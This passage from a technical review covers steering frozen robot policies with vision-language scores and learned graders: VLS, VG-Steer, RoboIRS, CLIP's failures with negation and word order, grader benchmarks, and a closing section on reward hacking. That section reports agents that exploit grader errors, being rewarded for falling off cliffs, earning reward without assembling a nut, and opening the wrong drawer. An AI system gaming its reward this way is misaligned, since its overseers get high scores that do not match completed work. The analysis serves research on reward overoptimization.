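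ITPS did reasonably well on the fixed parts of the scene but failed with the cubes, whose positions changed between episodes. The methods also use different information. VLS measures the cube's current position, while DynaGuide has to infer it from image features, and its example pictures may show the cube elsewhere. The 94% may include episodes in which the robot only touched a cube and nudged it slightly, since that counted as success in Du and Song's version of the test.

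Removing the gradient from VLS reduced success in CALVIN almost to zero, even with spreading and resampling. Removing either spreading or resampling affected success much less, though the robot took longer. Resampling only copies candidates that the policy has already begun to form, so it probably had few good ones to copy when the policy rarely began the right behaviour.

The real-robot tests used a Franka arm and π0.5, with 20 attempts per task. In familiar settings, where the instruction determined which fruit to pick up and which plate to put it on, VLS averaged 69%, 19 points more than π0.5 alone. VLS also beat π0.5 alone when the researchers introduced a yellow plate or swapped two plates. In the hardest test, they replaced a banana with a mug the policy had never seen and asked the robot to put the mug on the green plate. VLS scored 40%, and π0.5 alone scored 0%. A correct grasp without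 a correct placement earned half credit, so the 40% may include attempts in which the robot picked up the mug but didn't place it correctly.

### A second laboratory's results

In *VG-Steer*, Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) ran the released VLS code on LIBERO-PRO to compare it with their own method. They also tested changed objects and wording, which π0.5 already handles well.

| Policy | Task | Position | Objects | Wording |
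|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| With VLS | 32.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 61.5% |
| With VLS, gradient only | 17.3% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 26.8% |
| With VG-Steer | 40.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% | 75.0% |
| With VG-Steer, real object detection | 24.8% | 24.5% | 47.5% | 55.3% |

When Bucker and colleagues tested VLS, it raised the average on task and position changes from 26.3% to 29.8%, a gain of 3.5 points compared with the 13 that Liu and colleagues had found. They matched the published settings, but they used a differently exported version of π0.5 and accessed the VLMs through a different service. The VLM also writes a somewhat different program each time. Bucker and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so their result is no more conclusive than the original, but the benefit evidently depends on details that a user may not control.

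The last two columns are more worrying. π0.5 already succeeded most of the time there, and VLS made it much worse. VG-Steer also made it worse, but by less. Guidance alters good actions as well as bad ones, so someone who leaves it on all the time would need a way to tell when the policy doesn't need help.

With a single candidate and fewer denoising steps, VLS did worse than no steering. In CALVIN, the gradient had seemed to account for nearly all of the improvement. The two experiments used different policies and tasks. Liu and colleagues also removed only one component at a time, so when either resampling or spreading was removed, the other may have partly made up for it.

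The extra candidates make generation much slower. Bucker and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds for π0.5 to produce a chunk and 70 with gradient-only VLS. The full system took about 20 times as long as π0.5 without steering, or well over a second. Liu and colleagues also name the delay as a limitation.

The LIBERO-PRO evaluation code for VLS takes the objects' outlines and labels from the simulator, and the main VG-Steer results use the same information. When Bucker and colleagues switched VG-Steer to a real object detector, its success rate on task changes fell from 40.8% to 24.8%, slightly below plain π0.5. They did not repeat this test for VLS, but VLS also relies on object positions, so its success rate would probably fall too.

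### Following a recorded motion

VG-Steer starts from one successful recording. A VLM chooses which distances and angles mattered in it, such as the distance from gripper to cable, and guidance makes the same quantities change in the same way in the new scene. At every denoising step, the program tries pushes of different sizes and keeps the one that brings the action closest to the recorded pattern, or applies no push if none helps. With a fixed push size, the average on task and position changes was 23.8%, lower than without guidance. Searching for the best size raised it to 35.0%, and standardising the length of the gradient as well raised it to 37.5%.

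Bucker and colleagues then tested how well the system redirects a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag, then placed a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table and named one of them. Without steering, the arm went for the named object in 54.2% of 24 attempts and bagged it in 33.3%. Steering raised these rates to 95.8% and 62.5%. Because only the name changed, this is good evidence that guidance can correct a policy's choice of goal. Guidance corrected the grasp less reliably, as with Du and Song's computer mouse.

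They also moved the cable away from where it had been in training. At moderate distances, guidance raised the number of successes from 8 to 17 of 27 attempts. At the largest distances, the robot failed all 12 attempts both with and without guidance. The guided gripper still arrived above the cable, but the policy could not complete the task from there.

Another criticism, from *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026), is that guidance stays within the policy's range of actions and can only handle preferences that are roughly differentiable or that a verifier can check. The experiments above suggest that this range has no sharp limit for movement through open space. It is much narrower for contact, where a gripper a centimetre out of place may miss the object.

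### Changing the policy's internal activations

One can also steer a frozen policy without a language-based score and without touching the action directly. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, change the activations inside the network, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an action. They first record up to 10 successful and 10 failed attempts at a task. A linear classifier learns to tell the activations of the two apart, and its weights form a direction v. During later attempts, the program changes an activation r to

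r + s·α·(‖r‖/‖v‖)·v

where α is the strength, as a fraction of the activation's own size, and s is +1 or −1. It might seem that the push should always go from failure towards success, but the researchers had to find the better sign for each task by trial. They interpret v as a quantity that a task can need more or less of. For π0.5, they changed one position in each layer, only at the last denoising step.

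Pushing action generation towards a higher score raised π0.5's average success rate on 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%, with improvements on 12 of them. Pushing in a random direction left the average at 44.0%, so the gain came from the learned direction.

| Method | Success | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without steering | 44.4% | 134 ms |
| Gradient of a success classifier | 43.6% | 138 ms |
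| Best of 16 candidates | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
| Average difference between success and failure | 62.6% | 136 ms |
| RoboIRS | 66.2% | 136 ms |

Selection worked here and gradient guidance did not, the reverse of Du and Song's result. Lei and colleagues modelled their guidance baseline on *Guided Action Flow* (2026), which uses the gradient of a learned critic. Their classifier's predictions of success depended mostly on the scene and little on the proposed action, so its gradient with respect to the action was weak. Such a classifier can be quite accurate while giving almost no indication of how the arm should move differently.

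These 15 tasks are not representative of LIBERO-PRO. Lei and colleagues chose tasks on which π0.5 succeeded roughly 10% to 85% of the time, because they needed examples of both success and failure. They also left out changes to instructions and to the appearance of objects, where π0.5 either almost always failed or almost always succeeded. The 66.2% therefore can't be compared with VLS's 36.81%.

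Unlike VLS, RoboIRS also needs practice in the new setting. To tune it for a task, the researchers used 20 attempts at each of five strengths, in addition to the recorded attempts. The result may not carry over to a similar task. The direction learned for picking out alphabet soup in one altered scene reduced success in another from about 59% to 46%. The robot had been confusing the soup with butter in the first scene and with salad dressing in the second.

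In tests on real robots with a changed visual background, the method raised success from 12 to 22 of 50 attempts at removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 of 50 at unplugging a USB connector. It can evidently make an unreliable skill more reliable, but a user can't give it a new goal in words, because its only information about the goal comes from which earlier attempts succeeded.

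## When the score matches the described goal

Steering by a written goal can only work as well as the score behind it. Rocamonde and colleagues ran the simplest tests of a plain CLIP score, using it as the only reward for training agents from scratch. These tests show which images, goals and models the score works with, but they don't test steering, because the agents were not already trained.

### Plain graphics and a poor view

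In MountainCar, a standard toy task, a car has to reach the top of a hill. With the task's usual plain graphics, CLIP's score peaked in roughly the right place but rose unevenly on the way there, and Rocamonde and colleagues could not train an agent to succeed. They then gave the car and the hill realistic textures. With these textures and goal-baseline regularisation, the score rose steadily as the car got higher, and agents reached the top every time for most regularisation strengths.

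The same thing happened with a simulated humanoid that had to learn to kneel. With the simulator's original colours and camera, it succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%. Replacing the camera that followed the robot with a fixed one, angled slightly down at it, raised it to 100%. An attempt counted as a success if one of the researchers judged that the robot spent at least half of it kneeling.

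The likely reason is again that CLIP learned from internet pictures. The scene's realism seems to matter more than the camera here, although the camera might have mattered more if the starting view had been worse.

### Larger CLIP models

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling experiment with four CLIP models. The agent trained with the largest model knelt in 100% of attempts, and the agents trained with the other three knelt in none.

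The scores themselves improved more gradually. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each model's scores and a person's labels of which frames showed kneeling. This distance shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. A designer could therefore have measured steady progress on labelled frames without being able to predict when training would start to work. The smallest model was trained on different data from the other three, so size may not explain the whole trend. But Baumli and colleagues also found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards.

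### Poses that look alike

The humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot because its feet are round. The other two failures are more informative. A humanoid with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't tell them apart. More tuning and different wording did not help much. These figures come from the best of four training runs, chosen by CLIP's score, so they show what the method can achieve, not how often it works.

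### What carries over to a trained agent

The score uses the same formula during training and deployment. If CLIP gives crossed arms and hanging arms nearly the same score, the score can't help an agent choose between them at either stage. Unrealistic graphics should also cause trouble at both stages. This fits ARP's results with the simulated robot arm, where frozen CLIP didn't help but tuned CLIP did.

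The success rates from training don't carry over to steering. A trained agent can already move, so the score may only have to rank a few plausible outcomes. A CLIP model too weak to train a robot to kneel from scratch might still distinguish a kneeling robot from a standing one. But training averages over many frames, so some random errors cancel out, while a steered agent may act on a single wrong score.

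### "No", "left of" and "three"

CLIP has difficulty with some instructions however realistic the image is, and negation is the best-measured example. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about which description fits a picture. On one set of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right answer said what was present, but only 3% when it said what was absent. Because 3% is far below chance, CLIP evidently favours captions that say things are present, even when those captions are wrong.

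Training does little to teach image-text models to handle negation. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), negation occurs in at most 0.7% of the captions these models learn from, so they seldom need the word "no" to tell the right caption from the others in a batch.

Suppose a robot has to clear a table, and its instruction is "a table with no cup on it". The instruction mentions a cup, so the score may well be higher with the cup on the table than without it. An agent steered by this score would leave the cup there, or even bring another one.

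Researchers usually try to fix this by tuning CLIP's text network on sentences with negation. *Not Just What's There* warns that this overwrites some of what the network had learned and may not help with other kinds of images. It proposes adding separate components to handle negation. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence that CLIP's embedding space already contains a direction associated with negation. They used it to make CLIP respond better to negated sentences without tuning.

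A user can also avoid the problem by describing the same goal without naming the cup, as in "a bare table". Or they can score "a cup on a table" separately and subtract that score, as Huang and colleagues did with car accidents. Sammani and colleagues note that VLMs that answer questions in text are typically very good at simple yes-or-no questions about an image. The user could therefore ask such a model whether there is a cup on the table and count "no" as success.

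Word order causes a different error. If a sentence's embedding were just the sum of one vector per word, then

t(red on yellow) = t_red + t_on + t_yellow = t(yellow on red)

and the two sentences would get identical scores for every image. Best-of-N selection or gradient guidance would then have no way to favour one arrangement over the other.

CLIP's text network is not quite this simple. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) studies whether CLIP connects each property with the right object, as in "a red cup and a blue plate". It finds that the image and text embeddings each contain this information, but the cosine between them makes poor use of it, so CLIP acts like a bag of words when it compares an image with a text. An agent told to put the red cup on the blue plate could therefore get a good score for putting a blue cup on a red plate.

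The paper also cites earlier findings that CLIP's text network struggles with spatial relations and numbers. In an example of the spatial problem from experiments by Mahmoudieh and colleagues, the score fell just as two objects came closest together. A robot steered by that score would stop short or move the objects apart again. With the instruction "put three blocks in the bowl", two blocks might score about as well as three, so the robot would get almost no extra reward for adding the third.

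It is unclear how much of this can be fixed by better training. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) assumes image and text networks that can place every embedding wherever it would be best. It lists requirements for the resulting space, including connecting properties to objects, distinguishing spatial arrangements and respecting negation, and concludes that no space can meet all of them. If that is right, part of the difficulty comes from reducing an image and a sentence to one vector each and comparing their directions, and a larger CLIP would not remove that part.

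### The same goal in different words

Models that answer in text avoid this restriction, but their scores can depend too much on how the user words the goal. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 checked paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. Rewording the instruction for the same video often changed a model's progress score substantially, and sometimes changed it from failure to success.

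The instability grew as the new wording moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it, while models trained specifically to grade robots were much more stable. *GridWM-Judge* reports a similar weakness in simple grid worlds, where verdicts also changed with the order of the evidence and the way the program drew the scene.

Rewording the goal in a way that shifts every score equally does no harm if the scores are only used to rank candidate actions, but it could make a robot that stops when the score reaches a threshold stop too early or not at all.

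### Grading real robots

The most detailed comparison of general models on robot recordings is RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues introduced in January 2026 alongside their trained RoboReward graders. It contains 2,831 recordings of 14 types of robot. Each of 22 models received a recording and an instruction and graded the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Of these recordings, 1,000 come from RoboArena, where people tested robot policies and scored their performance. The rest are successful demonstrations from 22 collections and failures that the researchers made from them. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot fails the instruction to clean the pot. A person then checked each grade.

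The main measure is the average distance between a model's grade and the correct one. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models had larger errors. The table gives errors for some of the others, both overall and on four groups of recordings.

| Model | Overall | RoboArena | Pick and place | Coffee and table-setting | Two arms with a towel |
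|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100 | 1.200 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.480 | 0.317 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.510 | 0.283 | 1.366 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.330 | 1.933 | 1.282 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.370 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.540 | 0.700 | 1.085 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 2.070 |
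| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 | 1.058 | 0.950 | 0.100 | 1.648 |

RoboReward 8B, a tuned version of the open model Qwen3-VL 8B, had the lowest overall error, but its errors varied widely between groups of recordings. On the coffee and table-setting recordings it was off by 1.2 grades on average, while Gemini 3 Flash, twelfth overall, was off by only 0.1. Tuning made the grader worse on this group, as it did with the smaller RoboReward 4B, whose error rose from 0.6 to 1.9. No model had an error below 1 on the recordings of two arms handling a towel.

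Larger models did not always do better. GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5, and the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was no better than the 8-billion-parameter version. But in the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the error fell steadily from 1.607 with 3 billion parameters to 0.991 with 72 billion.

The overall figures weight each group equally, whether it contains 19 recordings or 1,000. Weighting each recording equally would give an error of about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, making RoboReward 8B's lead somewhat clearer.

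A more serious reason for caution about this ranking is that GPT-5 mini and RoboReward may have an advantage on these recordings. GPT-5 mini helped write the failed instructions and checked the resulting grades, and the human reviewers could read its reasons. RoboReward was trained on grades made the same way. On RoboArena, where the grades started out as human scores, GPT-5 mini did no better than the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B. RoboReward 8B still came first there, but tuning reduced its error by only 0.08, compared with 0.23 overall.

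The test instructions were new to RoboReward, but its training data included recordings from the same collections. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well RoboReward handles new tasks on familiar robots.

When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without the added failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, although its error on RoboArena hardly changed. RoboArena's real failures come from only one type of robot, and they were evidently not enough to teach the model about failures elsewhere.

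### Do better grades lead to better robots?

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a grader's accuracy and the success of agents trained with it. They then tried two graders on a real robot arm. The robot's policy stayed frozen while a small added network learned to choose the random noise from which the policy generated its actions, using the grades as its reward.

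| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each rate comes from 20 attempts. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model, was trained partly on robot data but still made some basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper had missed the handle and the drawer was still shut, and 2 out of 5 when the drawer had opened. It also gave full marks when the monkey was hanging in the air above the towel.

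When asked to describe the first video, the model named the objects correctly but then reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in what usually happens in such videos. This is a particular problem for steering, because an accurate score is most useful when the robot has almost succeeded.

*Large Reward Models*, by Wu and colleagues, is less encouraging about how well benchmark results carry over. They used several graders to further train π0.5 in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator. Without this extra training, the policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Their own progress grader raised this to 58.9%, close to the 60.7% achieved with the simulator's true reward. RoboReward 8B, which scored highest on RoboRewardBench, lowered it to 53.4%.

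This comparison is a little unfair to RoboReward, which was trained to grade whole episodes but was used here to produce a score every ten steps. The differences are also small, and each comes from a single trained policy. Still, a model that grades finished attempts well may give poor guidance partway through an attempt.

Tuning helped some of Wu and colleagues' graders but not others. Their tuned completion grader was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the untuned model. Adding up all three graders' scores worked less well than using any one grader alone.

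On real robots, they used progress scores to pick the better attempts from the 60 recorded for each task, then trained the policy to imitate those.

| Task | Before | Chosen by untuned Qwen3-VL | Chosen by tuned grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

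The untuned model's scores helped on two tasks and hurt on two others. The harm was clearest on the drawer task, where success fell by more than half. A user who tried only the tissue task would have thought the model was an excellent grader.

### Tuned graders on unfamiliar robots

The benefit of tuning can disappear on a new robot. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 recorded episodes to estimate whether an attempt succeeded. The model receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures.

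| Test recordings | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar robot arm, 268 episodes | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Unfamiliar labs and robots, 459 episodes | 79.4% | 78.2% |

Tuning clearly helped on the familiar arm but not elsewhere, even though Chen had added a penalty to keep the model close to its original answers on some of the training data. A version without this penalty did worse on the unfamiliar recordings.

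The probabilities also became less trustworthy. They differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points on the familiar arm and about 15 on unfamiliar recordings. Someone who sets a threshold using one robot would therefore need to check it again on another.

RoboJev scored a random success from the unfamiliar recordings above a random failure 89% of the time when given all its usual images, but 78% of the time when given only the final frame. A plain CLIP score always has this limitation because it uses a single image.

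*Robometer* (2026) uses earlier frames differently, to track whether progress is still rising over a short period. It reports a failure when the connection between progress and time becomes too weak, which can reveal a stuck robot before the attempt ends.

### Describing before judging

General models have improved quickly since the RoboReward comparison, but they still tend to rate the robot as successful by default. For example, in *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to grade a robot "unfolding the shirt" from a video of it folding one. The model wrote a program that gave higher rewards the more the picture changed from frame to frame, so any movement counted as progress.

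Their method, D&A, keeps the instruction away from the part of the process that describes the video:

1. A VLM lists the objects in the scene, using both the instruction and the video.
2. The VLM describes what happens in the video. It receives the list of objects but not the instruction.
3. In a separate call, a model reads the instruction and the description, states what the finished task would look like, and estimates progress at each frame.

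The list of objects matters because someone describing a shelf of books may not mention the one the robot was supposed to take. Without the list, separating description from judgement made the results worse. The score for ranking attempts from failed to optimal was 0.457 without the list and 0.626 with it, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

Memmel and colleagues also built a new benchmark with 14 tasks for a two-armed robot, including building a tower of five blocks and measuring exactly 16 grams of coffee. They recorded 27 successes and 27 failures and wrote ten versions of each instruction. The same ranking measure gave these results:

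| Grader | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 |
| Robometer, tuned | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | 0.44 |
| RoboReward, tuned | 0.43 |
| GVL | 0.27 |
| TOPReward | 0.24 |

In one failed attempt at the coffee task, D&A read 14.8 grams off the scale and scored progress at 92%. CLIP's plain score would be very unlikely to reflect such a difference. But D&A has trouble with precise positions and distances because its second stage receives only a text description.

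Memmel and colleagues then used D&A to correct a real robot. Told to put the fruit in the bowl, π0 kept grasping an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded only 10% of the time. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the policy stayed frozen while a small network learned which noise to feed it. After about 90 minutes, the robot succeeded every time. With TOPReward's scores instead, which were high for both the cone and the banana, it succeeded 5% of the time.

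This is a good example of an accurate score changing which object a frozen policy goes for. The comparison with TOPReward is harder to interpret because the two graders used different underlying models.

### Large general models or small tuned ones?

By November 2026, the best general models had caught up with the small tuned graders on RoboRewardBench. D&A with GPT-6 Astra had an error of 0.63, slightly below RoboReward 8B's 0.665. GPT-5.5 also reached 0.63 when asked directly and allowed to reason for longer, so the improvement did not depend on D&A. The general models had a much larger lead on Memmel and colleagues' own benchmark, which contains unfamiliar tasks.

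Chen's results are closer. On the familiar robot arm, RoboJev's 95.2% was not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra's 93.3%, although GPT-6 Astra received only four frames. On two tasks missing from RoboJev's robot training, GPT-6 Astra led 96.3% to 92.5%.

A large general model therefore looks like the better choice for a new robot or an unusual instruction, if there is time to wait for it. Memmel and colleagues timed D&A with Gemini models at 24 to 58 seconds per recording. RoboJev needed about a quarter of a second on a data-centre graphics card, and Wu and colleagues' progress grader took about 0.36 seconds per query. Jeung and colleagues found that small tuned graders are also less sensitive to wording. These graders make more sense for a robot that repeats similar tasks in the same place and needs a score every few moments.

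Sometimes no grader can give a reliable answer because the camera didn't record enough. Chen had a person label 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and in 65 of them it was unclear whether the robot had succeeded. In such cases, a second camera would probably help more than a better model.

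## What happens when an agent exploits errors in the score

A grader can be right about most recordings and still mislead an agent. Benchmarks such as RoboRewardBench measure a grader's average error on recordings the agent did not choose. But a steered agent takes the action that scores highest, which may be a good action or one the grader overrates. The harder a system searches for high scores, the more overrated actions it finds. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent's score rises because of these errors and not because it is doing the task.

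### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Suppose each action that a policy proposes has a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is fairly good, since its correlation with the true value is 0.71.

If the score were perfect, the best of five candidates would have an expected value of 1.16, according to a University of Washington table of such averages. With the noisy score, the winner's expected score is 1.64, but only half of that is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for means of zero is

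E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Here both variances are 1, so the expected true value is u/2.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | With a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 40 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 2.16 |

The average error over all candidates is zero, but the score overrates the winner by 0.82 with five candidates and by 1.53 with 40. Adding candidates still helps, because under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected value.

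But searching more candidates can make the result worse if a few errors are very large. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a glitch that adds 10 to its score. With 40 candidates, the glitch rarely occurs, and the winner's expected true value is 1.47. With 1,000 candidates, the glitch occurs 63% of the time and a candidate that triggers it almost always wins, so the expected true value falls to about 0.97.

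Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the extreme case, where errors are heavy-tailed. This means, roughly, that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare, so a longer search keeps finding bigger ones. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error, and selecting for it is no better than picking at random. The expected true value instead grows without limit as the score rises if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit.

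Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two language reward models were consistent with light tails. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the complete loss, and a cosine can never exceed 1. But a bounded score can still allow failures like the glitch. An odd camera view with a CLIP score of 0.35 will beat a real success that scores 0.30.

### How far selection can move the policy

The usual measure of how far selection changes a policy's behaviour is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the chosen actions have become. Many papers treat log N − (N−1)/N as its exact value for best-of-N selection. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound:

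KL ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

The bound on the divergence is 0.81 for five candidates and 2.71 for 40, but the true divergence can be much lower. For example, if a policy has only two equally likely actions, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many candidates there are.

These figures are for a single decision. A robot that picks from 40 candidates 20 times in an episode could move up to 20 times as far from its usual behaviour, so the bound for the whole episode is about 54.

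### How hard each method searches

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with full reinforcement learning, using language models. A large reward model stood in for people's real preferences, and smaller models learned to imitate it. As the search against a smaller model became harder, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

- best-of-N: R = d·(α − β·d)
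- reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it still held at 60,000. Independent normal errors alone would never make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the search reaching outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve and to over-optimize, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. The two looked more alike when compared by how much the learned score had risen. That rise is therefore probably the better warning sign for someone steering a robot.

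| Method | What sets the pressure | How it can reach an error |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | Number of updates | Repeats and strengthens whatever scored well |
| Best-of-N | N | The policy has to propose it |
| Gradient guidance | Strength λ | Pushes the action towards it |
| Return conditioning | Target return | The target has to call for it |

Best-of-N sampling can make an action at most N times as probable. If a policy proposes an exploit once in a million actions, picking the best of 40 proposals will select it at most 40 times in a million. Training has no such limit because each update starts from the behaviour the last one produced, so an exploit first found by chance can become common.

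Gradient guidance can reach an exploit even if the policy doesn't propose it, because it pushes the action towards a higher score whether or not that makes the action better. In the normal example, ideal guidance of strength λ raises both the expected true value and the expected error by λ. A learned score may have much worse errors just outside its training data, and following the gradient can lead straight to them. Few studies seem to have measured how quickly this happens in robot guidance.

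Return conditioning exploits errors in the score less, provided that the target is realistic. In the normal example, a score at the 90% quantile, which ARP targets in the games, has an expected true value of 0.91, about the same as picking the best of six. The theorem on heavy tails concerns ever higher thresholds, so it would apply more closely to a user who kept raising the target. Gao and colleagues suggest testing Decision Transformers by plotting the true reward they achieve against the reward requested, which would be a useful test of ARP too.

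### False positives and false negatives

A false positive rewards an agent that has not followed the instruction, and a false negative withholds the reward from one that has. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested which error does more harm. They trained agents in three games where rewards are rare: Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter and a navigation task in the grid world Minigrid. Besides the game's own reward, the agents received rewards when an image-text or video-text model scored them as following a list of written instructions.

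The extra rewards mostly made the agents worse. An ordinary agent scored 24.9 in Minigrid and 16.8 in Crafter without them, but 12.4 and 9.4 with rewards based on single frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. The similarity scores also stayed high when the researchers negated an instruction, reversed a recording or cut out one of two required steps.

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built a reward that identified every subgoal correctly, then made two flawed versions of it. One removed x% of the rewarded states. The other kept all the correct rewards but added a single reward of 0.1 at each place in x% of the map. The agents did worse with the false rewards than with the missing ones. The comparison isn't quite even, since x% of a map usually contains many more places than x% of the subgoals. The researchers also acknowledge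 that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm.

Their explanation treats the extra reward as an estimate h(s) of how much reward lies ahead from state s. The estimate is pessimistic if, in every state,

max_a ( r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s')] ) ≥ h(s)

so that at least one action leads to something as good as the estimate promised. Suppose the estimate for a cliff edge is 0.9 when its true value is 0.2, and the estimates for the states that follow are accurate. No action from the edge is worth more than 0.2, so the condition fails, and the agent has been drawn to a place that leads nowhere. Huang and colleagues prove that false positives can raise an upper bound on the gap between the agent and the best policy, while false negatives leave the bound in place. A higher bound doesn't have to mean a worse agent, so the argument supports the experiment but can't replace it.

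The same asymmetry probably applies to choosing among proposed actions. A verifier that underrates one good candidate out of 40 may still choose another good one, but if it overrates one bad candidate, the robot carries out that action.

### High scores without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using only a VLM's judgments of whether it had succeeded. Over five training runs, the agent collected more and more reward but never completed the task. The VLM tended to report success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

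More capable models make similar mistakes. *SOLE-R1* compares the progress graders reported with the true progress of agents trained on their scores. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly by giving high scores to agents that had not done the task. They missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, and gave credit when objects were merely close together or lined up. Agents reached at least 50% success on 7 of 40 tasks with GPT-5's scores and on 5 with Gemini's, compared with 24 for SOLE-R1's specially trained grader. When that grader failed, it was more often because its scores varied too little for the agent to learn from.

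By contrast, *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which used CLIP to train a humanoid to kneel, reports little evidence of reward hacking. Some behaviour in early experiments with smaller CLIP models had looked like reward hacking, but it disappeared entirely with larger ones. Baumli and colleagues also saw no reward hacking within their training budget, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood stronger optimization.

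Larger reward models seem harder to exploit, but the evidence from CLIP is limited. Lindner and colleagues describe a preliminary observation without measurements, and leave open how well the method works under stronger optimisation. Their humanoid was also alone in the scene, so it couldn't earn a high score by handling the wrong object. Agents still exploited GPT-5's errors, even though it is almost certainly much larger than any CLIP model.

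### Opening the wrong drawer

Reward hacking is harder to notice when the agent is also getting better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a set whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further out instead, which the researchers call a wrong-object failure. The table shows how these rates changed after training with different rewards.

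| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's true signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer scored a success above a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Someone who checked only the success rate or the overall accuracy would have missed this problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because in most failed attempts the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to tell from successes.

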